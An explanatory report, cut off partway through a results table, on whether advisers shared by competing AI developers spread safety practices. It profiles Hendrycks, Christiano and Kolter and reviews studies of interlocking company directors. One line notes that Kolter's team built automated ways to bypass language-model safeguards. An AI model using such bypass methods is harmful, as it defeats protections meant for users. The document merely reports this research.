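# Safety advisers shared by competing AI developers: do they spread safety practices?

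## What is a shared safety adviser, and how could one spread a practice?

A shared safety adviser is a person who advises two or more AI companies on safety, or helps oversee it there, either at the same time or in close succession. Few people fit this description. The clearest example is Dan Hendrycks, founder of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who was already advising Elon Musk's company xAI when Fortune (2024) reported that he had also become an adviser to Scale AI. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, fits more loosely. Shared advisers are of interest because the companies compete. Someone with a role at two rivals may bring a useful safety practice from one to the other, but may also pass on information that should stay confidential. There is little direct evidence from AI companies, and most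 of what researchers know about people with roles at two firms comes from studies of company directors in other industries.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which the law defines by annual revenue. National Law Review notes that this includes their affiliates' revenue. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

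Data companies such as Scale AI sell the labelled examples, human ratings of model answers and test questions that developers use to train and test their models. A company that only sells data falls outside the Californian definition because it trains no frontier model, but it often serves several rival developers at once and can probably infer from their orders what each is trying to teach its models. Someone who advises one developer and one data company is therefore more closely connected to the developer's rivals than one would guess from the two job titles.

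### What each role can see and decide

The word "adviser" covers very different positions. An adviser's ability to spread a practice depends on how much they can see inside the company, what they can decide there, and to whom they owe a duty.

| Role | Sees | Decides | Owes a duty to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal adviser | Whatever staff choose to mention | Nothing | Nobody, unless the adviser has signed a confidentiality agreement |
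| Paid adviser | What the company shares for the work | Nothing, but can recommend | The company, as far as the contract goes |
| Board observer | Board papers and meetings, minus what the contract withholds | No vote, but can question and argue | The company, as far as the contract goes; perhaps also the investor who made the appointment |
| Director | Nearly everything | Votes on what comes before the board | The company, by law |
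| Outside evaluator | The models and documents the developer opens up | Its own findings | The developer under contract, and the evaluator's own organisation |
| Employee who changes company | What the job required, at each employer in turn | Whatever the post allowed | The current employer, and the former one where secrets are concerned |

In *The Board Observer*, Gasaway and Winter (2025) compare directors and board observers under Delaware law, which governs many American corporations. A director has almost unlimited access to company information and owes the company duties of care and loyalty. The duty of loyalty generally requires the director to keep board information confidential. An observer, usually someone an investor sends to watch over its stake, can attend meetings and ask pointed questions but has no vote and no such duties. What the observer may see and must keep confidential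 depends mainly on a contract. These contracts often exclude trade secrets if the observer or the investor could be a competitor.

Observers are common in private companies (82% of the venture funds in a January 2024 survey used them), so it matters that the arrangement is loose. The model contract of the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, required observers to treat information in a "fiduciary manner", roughly as a trustee would, until the association removed the phrase in 2020. The law firm Stradley Ronon points out that an observer may owe fiduciary duties to the investor, so the observer's loyalty may not lie with the company.

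Advisers are subject to less law than directors and usually have less access than observers. Beltran (2023) lists Hendrycks on xAI's "advising team" and Musk as its director. Time reports that Hendrycks receives token pay and no equity from xAI, which removes a financial motive for favouring one company. Such terms don't give an adviser a vote or settle what the adviser may repeat elsewhere.

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that studies what the most advanced AI agents can do, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but they give it a good deal of free access to their models. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, says several companies have voluntarily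 provided it before a model's release. Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If qualified auditors are scarce, some of the six may end up sharing one.

Employees who change companies probably carry the most detailed knowledge, because they have done the work themselves. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His job was to build models, not to oversee their safety, so he wasn't a shared adviser. But whenever two developers follow the same safety practice, the reason may be that employees like him moved between companies.

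### From company A to company B

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to the results. Many frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. Suppose company A has a good method for setting thresholds, company B has none, and one person advises both.

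For the method to spread from A to B through the adviser, the adviser must learn of it at A, judge it good, be free to mention it at B, and be listened to there. B must then adopt the method and keep following it. Norm diffusion, meaning the spread of a practice and of the belief that it is expected, can happen through an adviser only if all these steps occur.

A practice can fail to spread beyond developer A because companies choose what to show advisers. Even an evaluator with privileged access may limit what its own staff share with each other. METR limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). A METR researcher who has tested one developer's model may therefore know nothing about a colleague's work on a rival's model.

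An adviser who does learn of A's method may have a low opinion of it or think it unsuitable for B. If B is a data company, for instance, it has no frontier model to set thresholds for, and would probably benefit more from a rule about who may handle hazardous training material.

Permission is the awkward step, because it conflicts with novelty. The adviser can talk freely about a method that A has published, but B could have read about it too. B has much more to gain from hearing about a method A has kept secret, which the adviser probably isn't allowed to share. An adviser can therefore contribute mainly judgement about which public practices are worth the trouble and what tends to go wrong with them. METR draws roughly this line for its own staff. They may say that a developer's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communication they should avoid saying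 that a named developer has nothing close to some level of capability. METR warns them that confirming a lack of access to something can also give information away.

Someone at B then has to be willing to take the advice. Virtue AI, a safety start-up, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI before Meta hired its founders and other specialists in late June 2026, as Jeon (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. Meta parted ways with them about three months later. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", and Jeon reports that the company attributed this to a clash of working styles. These explanations don't show what Meta thought of any practice the group may have brought, and Meta said that its safety work would continue. But three months is a short time to change how a large company tests its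 models, even for employees, and an outside adviser with a few hours a month is in a weaker position to argue for changes.

Companies can adopt a practice to different degrees, and two that both have "capability thresholds" may be measuring quite different things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with such thresholds in their policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks to assess their models, and most of the others don't.

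METR writes on its *Careers* page that it helped propose frontier safety policies, which most major AI developers have now adopted. This is METR's account of its own influence, and developers adopting the policies later doesn't prove that METR caused it. But if the account is even half right, an outside organisation got most of the industry to adopt a practice, and it may not have needed a shared adviser to do so.

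Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company follows the practices it has adopted. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while presenting itself as the safe company. The accusation calls for some caution because the center's founder has advised one of Anthropic's competitors. Still, counting published frameworks would not reveal the kind of gap it alleges between public commitments and conduct.

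The whole chain can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. For example, using an invented figure, if each of the six steps (learning, judging, permission, hearing, adopting, keeping) has a 0.8 probability of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the probability that the practice reaches B and stays there is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If a contract forbids the adviser to mention the method, the permission step has zero probability of success, and so does the whole chain, however receptive B might have been.

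### Counting the ties

When one person sits on the boards of two companies, researchers call the tie an interlock, or a horizontal interlock if the companies compete in the same market. Most shared advisers are not directors, but their ties can be counted the same way. An adviser to *k* companies creates one tie for each pair of them, or *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties. Two companies give one tie, three give three (A–B, A–C and B–C), and four give six. METR's five listed partners give ten. In a field as small as frontier AI, a single adviser can link a large share of the pairs. Six companies form 15 pairs, so an adviser to three of them would link a fifth.

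However, three ties through one person are not the same as three ties through three people. Suppose that A has the practice, B and C do not, and the earlier 0.8 figures apply. With a single adviser, learning, judging and permission happen only once, so they succeed for both B and C or fail for both (assuming the adviser thinks the practice equally suitable for each). Both companies then end up with the practice with probability 0.13, and neither does with probability 0.61. If two independent advisers link A to B and A to C separately, these probabilities are 0.07 and 0.54. Each company's own chance is 0.26 in either case, but B and C finish in the same position about 74% of the time with one adviser and 61% with two.

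### Three claims about shared advisers

Finding two companies with the same adviser and the same rule is not enough to show that shared advisers spread safety practices. The later adopter may have copied the rule from a connected organisation, which is called contagion. The match could also come from homophily, the tendency of similar organisations to be connected. A company that already worries about dangerous abilities is more likely both to take on a safety adviser and to write a framework. Timing helps to separate the two explanations, since under contagion the later adopter should act only after the connection exists. Knowing what the adviser said to that company would help more, but outsiders seldom know this.

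A second claim is that these people face dilemmas of confidentiality. An adviser who learns at developer A about a flaw that developer B's models probably share has a reason to warn B, but has promised A not to. The standard remedy for divided duties is recusal, which means stepping out of a decision because of an interest or duty elsewhere. Recusal fits this case badly because the adviser still knows about the flaw, and B loses the adviser's help when it would have been useful.

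The third claim is that shared advisers make companies' views of risk more alike. Musk was already explaining xAI's purpose in terms of whether AI would destroy humanity when Hendrycks joined, so that one appointment doesn't seem to have fixed the company's outlook. VentureBeat implied otherwise in a headline that called xAI the fourth top research lab focused on "AI apocalypse". If an adviser does shape what several companies worry about, those companies become prone to correlated error, which means making the same mistakes because they share sources or assumptions. Agreement among their safety teams would then be weaker evidence than agreement among teams that had reached the same view separately.

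## Who has advised or overseen more than one AI developer?

At least three people have held safety roles at more than one AI company. Dan Hendrycks advised several at the same time, for almost no pay and without a vote. Paul Christiano has helped oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI, at times more than two years apart. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety committee and has advised a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. Their titles and dates are mostly public, but there is little public information about what they could see inside the companies.

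### Dan Hendrycks

In 2023, when the press reported that Elon Musk would found a new AI organisation, the newsletter of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety predicted that this would increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. According to Time, Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, which led to his recruitment. He met Musk only late in the interviews. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and Peters and Roth (2023) reported Hendrycks's appointment as an adviser the same month in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*.

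Hendrycks didn't withdraw the warning when he joined. He expected Musk's resources to make xAI a leading company, and he preferred to be the one advising it on safety. This is a reasonable argument if xAI listened to him. But the company gained the reputation that comes with a well-known safety adviser either way, and outsiders would have had trouble telling whether it listened.

xAI paid him $1 a year and gave him no equity. Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) still listed him as the company's safety adviser in April 2025, on the same terms.

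He became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November 2024, again without equity. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him comparing the new role's pay with the old one's: "$12 a year instead of $1". He also said that he and Scale had already spent a year collaborating on research and on evaluating the safety and capabilities of models. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists both advisory roles in the present tense, so he held them at the same time.

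Scale may have wanted his contacts as well as his safety advice. Goldman pointed out that he had connections throughout the AI industry and that his closeness to Musk could strengthen the company's ties to the incoming Trump administration. Scale didn't immediately respond to her request for comment, so its reasons are unknown. Those reasons could affect whether a practice spreads, because a company that hires an adviser for his contacts may have little interest in his views on testing.

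Much less is known about Hendrycks's later role at Meta AI. None of the profiles above mentions it, and its start date, pay and terms are unknown. One guess, based on the sequence of jobs, is that the connection came through Alexandr Wang, who was Scale's chief executive when Hendrycks joined and is now Meta's chief AI officer (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

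All these roles had ended by November 18, 2026, and one or more may have ended sooner. Hendrycks spoke on a panel at the New York Times' DealBook Summit that day and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier, but it doesn't list the companies. If Hendrycks kept both the xAI and Scale positions until that day, he earned about $27 from the two together.

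Such small sums don't rule out other financial links. A company can also fund an adviser's nonprofit or pay for joint research, and the financial terms of the center's work with Scale are unknown. Pay is also a poor measure of influence. Better evidence would be which models and documents the companies showed him, how often he talked to their staff, and whether anyone had to respond to his recommendations, but none of this is public.

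### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human interests.

By 2023 he had a formal role at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, names him as one of the first five trustees of the Trust, which was designed to stop the company's board from answering only to investors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

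Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust for one-year terms after a year-long search. The serving trustees choose any new trustees (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and don't share in its profits. Anthropic says they are paid only for their time and service.

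Christiano had less power as a trustee than this description suggests. The Trust was to gain board seats gradually, reaching a majority within four years, and he left early in that period. (Directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority, as Anthropic announced when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.) A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company expected the Trust to stay out of day-to-day decisions, so a trustee could help choose Anthropic's directors and still learn little about how its staff tested models.

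ARC may have been a better channel for testing methods. Its evaluations team, which worked on tests for dangerous abilities, became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. Until then, Christiano had for some months been both a trustee of Anthropic's Trust and the head of an organisation working out how to test AI developers' models. If Anthropic's testing came to resemble ARC's in those months, it would be hard to tell whether the Trust had contributed.

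He stepped down from the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another of the first trustees, Jason Matheny, had already left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he runs.

The government institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Christiano became a senior technical adviser. At both the institute and its successor, he worked on evaluating frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security. An official in that position may well see more of what rival developers are doing than any company's adviser does. But the official serves the government and has less freedom to suggest improvements to one company based on what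 another has shown them.

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he would still spend some of his time advising governments and AI developers, but he did not name the developers. On September 9 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It is not public whether he was still advising another developer by then. If he was, he had become a shared adviser in the strictest sense, with roles at two competitors at the same time.

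#### What he can do at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation states that Christiano is one of its directors and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* instead reported that he was joining both boards as a director.

His seat at the Foundation gives him more power than the word "observer" implies. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* says that the Foundation owns about 26% of the company's shares but has special rights to appoint all of its directors and replace them at any time. Until then, the two boards had been nearly identical, and nine people sat on both.

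Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which governs those practices across OpenAI. Another commenter quoted the company's agreement with California's attorney general, under which the committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. This is far more power than an adviser like Hendrycks had, but it belongs to the committee, so Christiano would have to persuade colleagues to use it. Several commenters doubted that the committee would constrain OpenAI in practice, and one remarked that a company can ignore its governance mechanisms.

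Christiano told a commenter that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST, the government agency that houses CAISI, and still held none. Neither the question nor his answer covered his time as an Anthropic trustee. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, but he disputed one commenter's account of the agreement's legal and practical effects. What the Foundation pays him, if anything, is unknown.

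Christiano kept his government position when he joined the Foundation, promising to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government work. Two years earlier, he had given up his Anthropic trusteeship when he entered government. His government title had since changed from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser, but his hours and seniority are not public, so it is unclear whether a change in the kind of post explains why he kept both roles this time.

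Christiano helped Anthropic and then, after a gap of about two years and five months, OpenAI. His knowledge of Anthropic's models as of April 2024 was probably of little use to OpenAI by September 2026, but what he learned about governance, such as which information a board of outsiders needs and when, would have stayed useful for longer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he hopes all frontier companies will strengthen safety oversight, and asks developers to share evidence about risk and work towards common safety standards. He adds that joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

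Some of his readers worried that the company would influence the adviser. One wrote on LessWrong that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. Another thought it sensible for some people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public, while others stay independent. An overseer who says less in public has fewer ways to spread a practice to companies he doesn't oversee.

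### Zico Kolter and the Gray Swan connection

OpenAI (2024) announced on August 8, 2024 that Kolter was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2023 his team developed automated ways to bypass the safeguards of large language models. The committee made recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and its members then included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

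Kolter now chairs the committee. He and Christiano, the two people whom OpenAI presented as technical safety experts, sit on the Foundation's board but are only observers on the company's board. They have no vote there, while Altman sits on both boards. Making them observers may be justified, because someone who isn't a director of the company can judge a release without owing the company a director's duties. Kolter's pay and any equity he has in OpenAI are unknown.

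Kolter's other relevant role is at Gray Swan AI, a start-up he co-founded that develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models. He was its chief technical adviser when he joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI disclosed this when it announced his appointment, along with his position as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and an earlier job at the software company C3.ai.

OpenAI didn't name Gray Swan's customers. If OpenAI is one, Kolter has an interest on both sides of the purchase. If OpenAI's rivals are customers, he has advised a company that may learn where their models fail. Each case would call for a different recusal, and the announcement doesn't describe any, though neither case implies that he has done anything improper.

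Hendrycks was also connected to Gray Swan, as an investor. In the summer of 2024, when he was playing a large part in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, critics alleged that he had a conflict of interest. They said the bill would require companies to use the kind of auditing tools Gray Swan developed. According to Goldman, Hendrycks responded on X that he would sell his stake and continue as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The size of the stake is not public, nor is whether or when Hendrycks completed the sale.

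If Hendrycks did stay on as he said, from August 2024 Gray Swan had one adviser who also advised xAI and another who helped oversee OpenAI. A practice could have spread from one developer to the other through these two advisers, though nothing public indicates that it did. A count of shared advisers alone would miss this path because no single person linked the two developers.

### The roles compared

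"Unknown" in the table means that the detail is not public or that no reliable account of it has turned up.

| Person and role | Dates | Pay and equity | Access | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, adviser to xAI | July 2023 to November 2026 at the latest | $1 a year, no equity | Unknown | None |
| Hendrycks, adviser to Scale AI | November 2024 to November 2026 at the latest | $12 a year, no equity | Unknown | None |
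| Hendrycks, role at Meta AI | Start unknown; over by November 18, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hendrycks, investor in and adviser to Gray Swan AI | Investor by summer 2024; other dates unknown | Unpaid as adviser; said he would sell his stake | Unknown | Unknown |
| Christiano, head of alignment research at OpenAI | 2017 to 2021 | Salary unknown; no equity by April 2024 | That of a senior employee | That of his post |
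| Christiano, Anthropic trustee | 2023 to April 2024 | Paid for time and service; no Anthropic equity | Notice of certain major actions; the rest unknown | A share in electing and removing some directors |
| Christiano, US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | From April 2024 | Unknown | Frontier models under evaluation, until his recusal | None over the companies' boards |
| Christiano, adviser to unnamed developers | Current in August 2026; other dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
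| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation director | From September 9, 2026 | Pay unknown; no OpenAI equity | Both boards and the safety committee | Foundation director and committee member; no vote on the company board |
| Kolter, OpenAI director, now at the Foundation | From August 8, 2024 | Unknown | Both boards and the safety committee | Chairs the committee; no vote on the company board |
| Kolter, co-founder of and adviser to Gray Swan AI | Adviser by August 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

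Hendrycks had the most ties, with roles at four companies, but the least power. If all his roles overlapped, they linked six pairs of companies, but only one pair, xAI and Meta, consists of two frontier developers. Christiano and Kolter have much more formal power, but neither has a documented seat at two frontier developers at once. So there is no known case of one person voting on safety at two competing developers at the same time, which would be the closest equivalent to the shared directors researchers have studied in other industries.

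### Near cases and a count

Several other people carried knowledge between AI companies without being shared advisers. Wang moved from running a data company to running AI at Meta. He had far more authority in both jobs than an adviser has, and safety was only part of each.

The security specialists who founded Virtue AI come closer to being shared advisers. Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo in June 2026 to strengthen security around its AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Their start-up had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, so Meta was at least the third frontier developer they had dealt with. But they were suppliers to the first two and employees of the third. A supplier sees only what it needs to make its product work, so it may learn a good deal about a model's weaknesses but nothing about how the company decides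 to release it.

Three is a minimum count, because developers also consult panels of outside experts on particular harms, and some of those experts may serve more than one company. Private advisory work is even harder to count. Christiano's advice to unnamed developers, for example, is publicly known only because he mentioned it himself.

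## Do practices spread between companies that share a director?

Practices do seem to spread between companies that share a director, though the effect is moderate and hard to prove. Researchers have looked for it in takeover defences, acquisitions, dividends and the deceptive backdating of stock options. Where they find it, sharing one director with a company that already has the practice typically raises the chance of adoption by about 25% to 60%. Nearly all of this evidence comes from large American companies that don't compete directly, so it applies only loosely to AI developers.

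### Poison pills and golden parachutes

The best-known example is the poison pill, a defence against hostile takeovers. It lets shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a bidder has bought more than a set fraction of the company, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A board can normally adopt a pill without asking shareholders, so directors who favour one can act quickly.

Gerald Davis's 1991 study tracked how poison pills spread through the Fortune 500 from 1984 to 1989. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) revisits the results and reports that the best predictor of whether a company would adopt a pill was its number of interlocks with companies that already had one. One such interlock raised the rate of adoption by about 60% compared with having none. Having three interlocks more than doubled the rate, and having six raised it to about 2.5 times as high.

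Allison and Potts (1999) reviewed this study among others in *Title Wave* and attributed less influence to interlocks. They pointed out that a company's size, ownership and existing takeover defences affected adoption at least as strongly. Some of the 60% also seems to come from having any interlocks, whether or not they are with adopters. If two companies have one interlock each and only the first company's is with an adopter, the first company's rate of adoption is about 39% higher than the second's, according to the coefficients that Chu and Davis reprint.

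In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), Davis and Henrich Greve compared poison pills with golden parachutes, which are contracts that pay executives large sums if they lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread quickly from board to board, while parachutes spread slowly among companies near each other. Pills spread faster partly because shared directors formed a dense national network, while local ties were much sparser. Two companies that share a director may therefore still have picked up a practice some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and their staff can exchange ideas without an adviser.

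### Measuring the effect of a tie

Davis used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a company is to adopt a practice in a given period if it hasn't done so already. A simple version is

*h* = *h*₀ × e^(*βa* + *γx*)

Here *h* is the company's chance of adopting this month, *h*₀ is the baseline chance, *a* is the number of ties to earlier adopters, and *x* stands for other traits, such as size. The coefficients *β* and *γ* measure how much *a* and *x* matter. Each tie multiplies *h* by e^*β*, so a 60% increase from one tie corresponds to a *β* of about 0.47. Davis's own version lets each further tie add less than the one before.

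Suppose, with invented figures, that a company without ties has a 3% chance of adopting a practice each month. Its chance of going two years without adopting is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, so its chance of adopting in that time is about 52%. If a shared director doubles the monthly chance to 6%, its chance of adopting within two years rises to about 77%.

After ten years the two figures are 97% and 99.9%. A tie can thus lead a company to adopt a practice much sooner while barely changing whether it eventually does. A researcher who looked only at the end of the decade might conclude that shared directors were irrelevant. Counting AI developers' safety frameworks now carries the same risk, because most of the leading companies already have one.

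### Acquisitions and backdated options

Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational imitation*, found signs of imitation in acquisitions too, which are much bigger decisions than adopting a pill. She examined acquisitions by 327 firms from 1981 to 1990 and found that managers who sat on other firms' boards tended to imitate those firms' acquisition activity. This explanation held up when she tested it against rival ones. Allison and Potts note that a firm's ratio of debt to equity was also a powerful predictor. But acquisitions by 193 German firms between 1982 and 1989 showed no significant evidence of imitation through shared directors.

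Bad practices can also spread through shared directors. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies backdated their options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the price was lower, which gave the recipient a hidden gain. In *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009) estimated that sharing a director with a company already known to backdate raised the likelihood that a firm would start, by an amount equal to about a third of the overall probability of backdating in their sample. In a hypothetical sample where 15% of companies backdated, the shared director would add about five percentage points.

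Backdating is in one way better evidence than the poison pill, because companies didn't disclose it. They couldn't have copied it from one another's public statements, and Bizjak and colleagues argue that the lack of disclosure also makes it unlikely that each company came up with it independently. Somebody probably passed it on in private, and shared directors could have done so, since boards have the main responsibility for executive pay.

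Lawyers may also have spread backdating. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, a study of law firms and backdating, is especially relevant to safety advisers because a law firm advises its clients without voting on anything. It found that the odds of a company backdating were 53 to 88% higher if its law firm had another client that did so, after accounting for interlocks and location. For a company that otherwise had a 10% chance of backdating, this means a chance of roughly 15 to 17%. However, the study identified backdating companies from later corrections to their accounts. A law firm that discovered the problem at one client may have checked its other clients more carefully, which would create a link in the data even if its lawyers had never encouraged anyone to backdate.

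### Why a director might carry a practice

The simplest explanation is that directors carry information. Someone who has watched one board adopt a pill can tell another what it cost and how shareholders reacted. If so, a shared director should make less difference to a company with other good sources of information. In *When Do Interlocks Matter?*, Haunschild and Christine Beckman tested this idea on acquisitions. Two of the three other sources they measured did weaken the influence of interlocks. One was the chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. But the third source strengthened it, perhaps because a company took an idea more seriously after hearing it twice. Haunschild and Beckman also found that information from similar companies was more influential than that from dissimilar ones.

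Davis assumed that all large companies knew about poison pills fairly early, because the press covered them widely and investment banks and law firms promoted them. Awareness alone therefore can't explain their spread. In his view, ties to adopters mattered because they supplied information that a board could trust. An adviser's judgement of a published safety method could matter for the same reason.

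A director or adviser can also make a practice seem legitimate. The law-firm study proposes that executives became desensitised to backdating when they learned from their lawyers that other companies did it. If so, the belief that backdating was normal was partly what spread. Beliefs about what is normal can lower standards as easily as raise them. An adviser who lets slip that another developer skips a certain safety test may make it easier for a company to skip the test too.

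Imitation requires even less thought, since a board may copy a familiar company without asking its reasons. *Second-Order Imitation* (Westphal, Seidel and Stewart, 2001) combined company records with surveys of Forbes and Fortune 500 companies and found that the habit of copying can spread. A company with ties to others that had chosen a policy by imitation could start imitating when it chose that policy and a different one. Comparing two companies' policies would miss this effect, because the companies may copy different policies.

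In 1997, James Westphal and Edward Zajac offered a more political explanation based on social exchange. Chief executives often serve as outside directors of other companies, and they have reason to go easy on each other if they expect the same treatment in return. Westphal and Zajac studied changes that made boards more independent of the chief executive. They found that executives who had lost some control over their own boards were more likely to support similar changes elsewhere. Allison and Potts consider the data consistent with the usual view that shared directors spread practices. If Westphal and Zajac are right, though, the mechanism would have little effect on most safety advisers, because they have no company of their own to lose control of.

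### Why some practices don't travel

Several studies found little or no evidence that shared directors spread practices. In 1993, Palmer, Jennings and Zhou studied the multidivisional form, in which a company organises itself into largely self-contained divisions. According to Allison and Potts, the study found that some interlocks with earlier adopters made a company more likely to reorganise in this way, while directional ones, usually those in which an executive of one company sits on the other's board, made it less likely. In separate studies from the 1980s, Fligstein and Kosnick found no evidence that interlocks were a key factor in similar changes.

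Allison and Potts noticed that shared directors tended to have less effect on adoption when the practice had larger consequences for the company. They explain this by dividing adoption into contact and choice. A shared director helps a company come into contact with a practice, but the company's choice to adopt it depends mostly on what it would gain or lose. Most studies record only adoption, so they don't distinguish companies that never heard of a practice from those that heard of it and declined.

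To isolate the effect of contact between companies, Allison and Potts proposed studying a practice that cost almost nothing to adopt, the title "chief executive officer". At the beginning of 1955, at most two of the 200 largest American industrial companies used it. More than half did by 1966, and all but one by 1975. Allison and Potts found no sign that the title improved performance or had any other serious purpose, so a company that came across it had little reason not to adopt it.

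The same reasoning suggests that a shared adviser could spread the vocabulary of a safety framework much more easily than a rule that might delay a profitable model. This is an inference from other industries, and it may not hold in AI, where a developer that fears a disaster or a lawsuit has its own reason to accept an expensive safeguard. Even so, an adviser's success in spreading inexpensive practices would be poor evidence of influence over expensive ones.

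### Contagion or similar companies?

All of these studies are open to the objection that companies choose their directors. A board that fears a takeover may recruit someone who has used a poison pill before, and then adopt a pill that it would have adopted anyway. The director joined before the adoption but didn't cause it, so checking the order of events rules out some cases of homophily but not this one.

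Controlling for size, industry or debt helps only with traits that researchers can measure. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that if a hidden trait affects both who is connected to whom and who adopts a practice, observational data on networks can't normally separate contagion from homophily without strong extra assumptions. A company's level of worry about risk is one such trait.

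One way around the problem is to find ties that form or break for reasons unrelated to the practice. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi 2025) describes two earlier attempts. Cheng and colleagues used clashes between companies' annual meeting dates, which make it harder for one person to serve on both boards. Foroughi and colleagues used state laws that changed the conditions for shareholder lawsuits. States passed these laws at different times, so a law could change governance at one company for reasons unrelated to the company it shared a director with.

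Shi's study opens with an example of why such methods are necessary. Bill Campbell, a Silicon Valley executive, sat on the boards of Intuit and Apple. Intuit started paying dividends in late 2011, and a few quarters later Apple resumed them after a gap of 17 years. Campbell may have helped persuade Apple, but Apple had also accumulated an enormous amount of cash by then and might well have resumed dividends without him.

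Many boards make directors retire at 70, 72 or 75, so a shared director's birthday can end the tie between two companies regardless of the companies' plans. Shi used this to study 39,951 pairs of American public companies that shared a single director at some point between 1994 and 2023. When the director turned 72, the probability that the tie still existed fell by about nine percentage points. Shi then estimated whether losing the tie made a company less likely to copy its partner, meaning to take the same action within four years.

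The table gives the results for eight corporate actions. The frequencies are averages per pair of companies per quarter. "Strong" means statistically significant at the 1% level and "weak" at the 10% level.

| Copied action | Average frequency | Estimated effect of a shared director | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dividend | 0.05% | +0.27 points | Strong |
| Stopping a dividend | 0.03% | +0.04 points | Not significant |
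| Raising a dividend by at least 20% | 0.6% | +1.01 points | Weak |
| Cutting a dividend by at least 20% | 0.1% | +0.25 points | Not significant |
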